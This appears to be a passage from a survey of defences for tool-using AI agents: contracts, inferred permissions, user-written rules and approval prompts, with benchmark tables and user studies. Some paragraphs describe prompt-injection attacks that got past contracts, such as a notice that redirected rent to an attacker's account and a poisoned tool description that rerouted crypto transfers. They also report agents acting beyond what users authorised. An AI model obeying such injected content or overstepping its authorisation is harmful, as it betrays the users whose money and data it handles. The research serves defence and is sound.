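| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 73.1 | 9.6 |
| Progent | 73.6 | 60.6 | 1.5 |
| FIDES | 56.9 | 53.3 | 0.4 |
| TraceGrant | 80.7 | 77.3 | 0 |

TraceGrant completed far more tasks than FIDES, but took about a third more time per task than an undefended agent. No attack succeeded on this benchmark, but that is weak evidence for the contracts themselves, because every attack also failed when the researchers removed only the contract. TraceGrant also stopped all 400 attacks on a second benchmark, but those attacks added malicious tools, and TraceGrant had fixed its list of tools before they appeared.

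In a more informative test, Liao and colleagues bypassed the model and sent the monitor 82 improper calls, such as payments with an argument from the wrong source or repeats of a finished step. The monitor rejected all of them. Without its checks on individual calls, it let through 88.6 percent.

The contract model can also misread the request. Two people wrote reference contracts for all 97 AgentDojo tasks. Compared with these, five of the generated contracts were too strict, which would block legitimate work, and none was too loose.

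Yet a contract can match its reference and still allow an attack. In a further test, attackers who knew the design and could read each contract tried 100 high-risk attacks, and two succeeded. In one, the user had asked the agent to read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment. The contract restricted which payment to change and the new amount, but not the recipient, which was an optional argument. The attacker put a different bank account in a notice, and the agent redirected the rent. No contract in the comparison had been looser than its reference, so the people who wrote the references had apparently overlooked the recipient too.

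In the other successful attack, the user asked the agent to pay a bill on which the attacker had changed the account number. The contract represented the request correctly, since the user did want to pay the account on the bill. Interpreting the request better would not have revealed that the bill had been altered.

### Permissions inferred from tools

A policy can also be based on the tool's code. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to read an MCP server's code and list the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. A container then blocks all other capabilities, and the user approves which folders and web addresses the server can access.

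Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9 percent of the generated lists were correct, but this figure is based on only 21 developers' answers. They sent lists to the developers of 96 popular servers, and 74 percent never replied. Seventeen developers accepted the list, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it and were not counted.

The researchers also wrote lists by hand for 48 servers. They compared 17 yes-or-no decisions for each server, and 96.4 percent matched. Most servers need only a few of the 17 capabilities, which makes a high match rate easier to reach. The lists were identical for 28 servers and had at least one error for each of the other 20. Of the 29 errors, 23 were omissions, which would stop a server from doing part of its job. The other six would give a server more authority than it needs.

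A permission list inferred from a server's code describes what the server does, which may differ from what it should do. The PDF converter that secretly uploaded files would receive network access unless a reviewer asked why it needed that access. Some attacks remain possible even when the permissions are correct. AgentBound stopped a maps server from contacting an attacker's address, but it did not stop an attack in which a poisoned tool description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers through a permitted service.

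Classifying tools by their descriptions alone is less reliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 sort 120 tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. Three people had labelled the same tools, which deliberately included ambiguous ones. If a user had forbidden one kind of action, the model's errors would have let through 14 percent of the tools that perform it and blocked 4 percent of the others. Asking the user when the model was uncertain reduced the 14 percent only to 11 percent, because the model was confident in most of its mistakes.

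### Rules in the user's own words

Users know their own wishes better than a developer does, but they may not state them precisely enough for software. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which accepts rules such as "never access files outside /project/". One model call translates the sentence into a formal rule, and another writes test cases. The system regenerates any rule that fails a test. Sixteen people wrote 48 rules, and ConLeash compiled and enforced 45 of them correctly. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. Its formal language also cannot express some clear rules, such as a ban on inviting people from outside the company.

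When no rule covers a call, ConLeash offers permissions of different scopes, such as one file or everything in its folder. Participants granted a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of decisions, compared with 13.3 percent when the only lasting option was "Always Allow" for the whole tool. Granting lasting permissions more often can be safer if each one is narrow, because a call outside the approved folder triggers a new prompt.

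Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real coding sessions. ConLeash caught 278 of 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved, while the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, caught six. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used its definition of which calls went beyond approval. Anthropic's reviewer checks for dangerous actions, and many of these calls were new but not dangerous.

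Yan tested rule-writing with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to allow each action. A second group decided only on those a model referred to them, which included all seven unnecessary ones. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

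| | Approve everything | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unnecessary action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Only 15 unnecessary actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule, while "never" rules blocked 31.

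The study does not show why this group approved more. Having written rules may have made them feel the agent was already under control, but Yan found no reliable difference in how much control the groups reported. The difference between this group and the group with a model reviewer was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, and all late recruits went into the rule-writing group. Some unnecessary actions are also welcome. All 31 rule-writers who were asked let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and many travellers would be glad of that call.

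### What people approve

Coding agents have produced much more data on approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high rate does not prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented, which suggests that they read some requests closely, although a user may reject a plan just to get a different design.

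To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

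Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a language model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers had caught six of the 116 it missed, so a second check by people working this way would have added very little.

These figures come from a company supporting its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

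Other evidence suggests that many people stop reading permission prompts. In the ConLeash study, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and people grant it more freedom as they gain experience.

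The rules that users write to avoid prompts can be very broad. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with `python` or `node`. Either program can run arbitrary code, so such a rule gives the agent close to the privilege of an unrestricted shell. Anthropic's automatic mode ignores such rules.

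The automatic reviewer can also misjudge consent. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user authorised, the reviewer missed 17 percent. Anthropic found that in most of these misses, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic does not recommend using the reviewer in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

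### Counting the requests

If attention is limited, a defence should be judged partly by how much of it the defence uses. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two measures. Let v(τᵢ) be the number of calls in the run τᵢ that the policy cannot approve by itself, so that a person has to decide. For n tasks,

human load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over the completed tasks,

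TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n.

Suppose an agent completes one task without help, completes another after two approvals, and fails a third after five. The human load is 2, the task completion rate with no approvals (TCR@0) is one-third, and the rate with at most two approvals (TCR@2) is two-thirds. The failed task adds nothing to the load, on the grounds that a person would have stopped it, but that person would still have had to read some of the requests.

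These measures change how earlier results look. Researchers usually compare a defended agent that may never ask for help with an ordinary agent that needs no permission. In practice, many ordinary agents ask before every consequential call. When Kolluri and colleagues gave all agents on AgentDojo the same right to ask, the label checks saved approvals. The table shows the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

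| Agent | Human load | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia is their own agent, built on FIDES. FIDES does not show its model the policies, so the model may open a hidden email unnecessarily, and its next call may then require approval. Prudentia shows its model the labels and each tool's policy. Before opening untrusted data, the model must explain why it needs them and list its planned next calls. With another model, o4-mini, this nearly halved the load, from 36.8 with FIDES to 19.2, while completion fell from 75.7 to 73.2 percent. Prudentia needed no approvals on a set of browser tasks, but those tasks only involved posting a comment or voting for a post, which the agent could do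 without reading a stranger's text.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten calls. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item, a careless endorsement lets the agent carry it out without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues do not offer a similar option for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

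The researchers ran these experiments without human participants, assuming that a person would approve every legitimate call and stop every harmful one. Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do this. Fewer approval requests would help, but even early in a session, before repeated prompts had tired them, the testers caught only about one in six dangerous commands.

A prompt's content may therefore matter as much as its frequency. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions that included the recipient or the amount, and those who were asked to approve every action still refused about 60 percent of the unnecessary ones. The groups and tasks differed too much to compare these participants directly with Anthropic's testers, and nobody in Yan's study faced more than 18 prompts.

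Approval remains useful when the user knows something the rules don't cover. None of the rules could establish that the account number on the altered bill was false, but a user who had paid the same company before might recognise the change. Liao and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation when such a critical detail changes. The prompt would have to show the new account number beside the old one, because a request to approve "send_money" doesn't show the user what changed.
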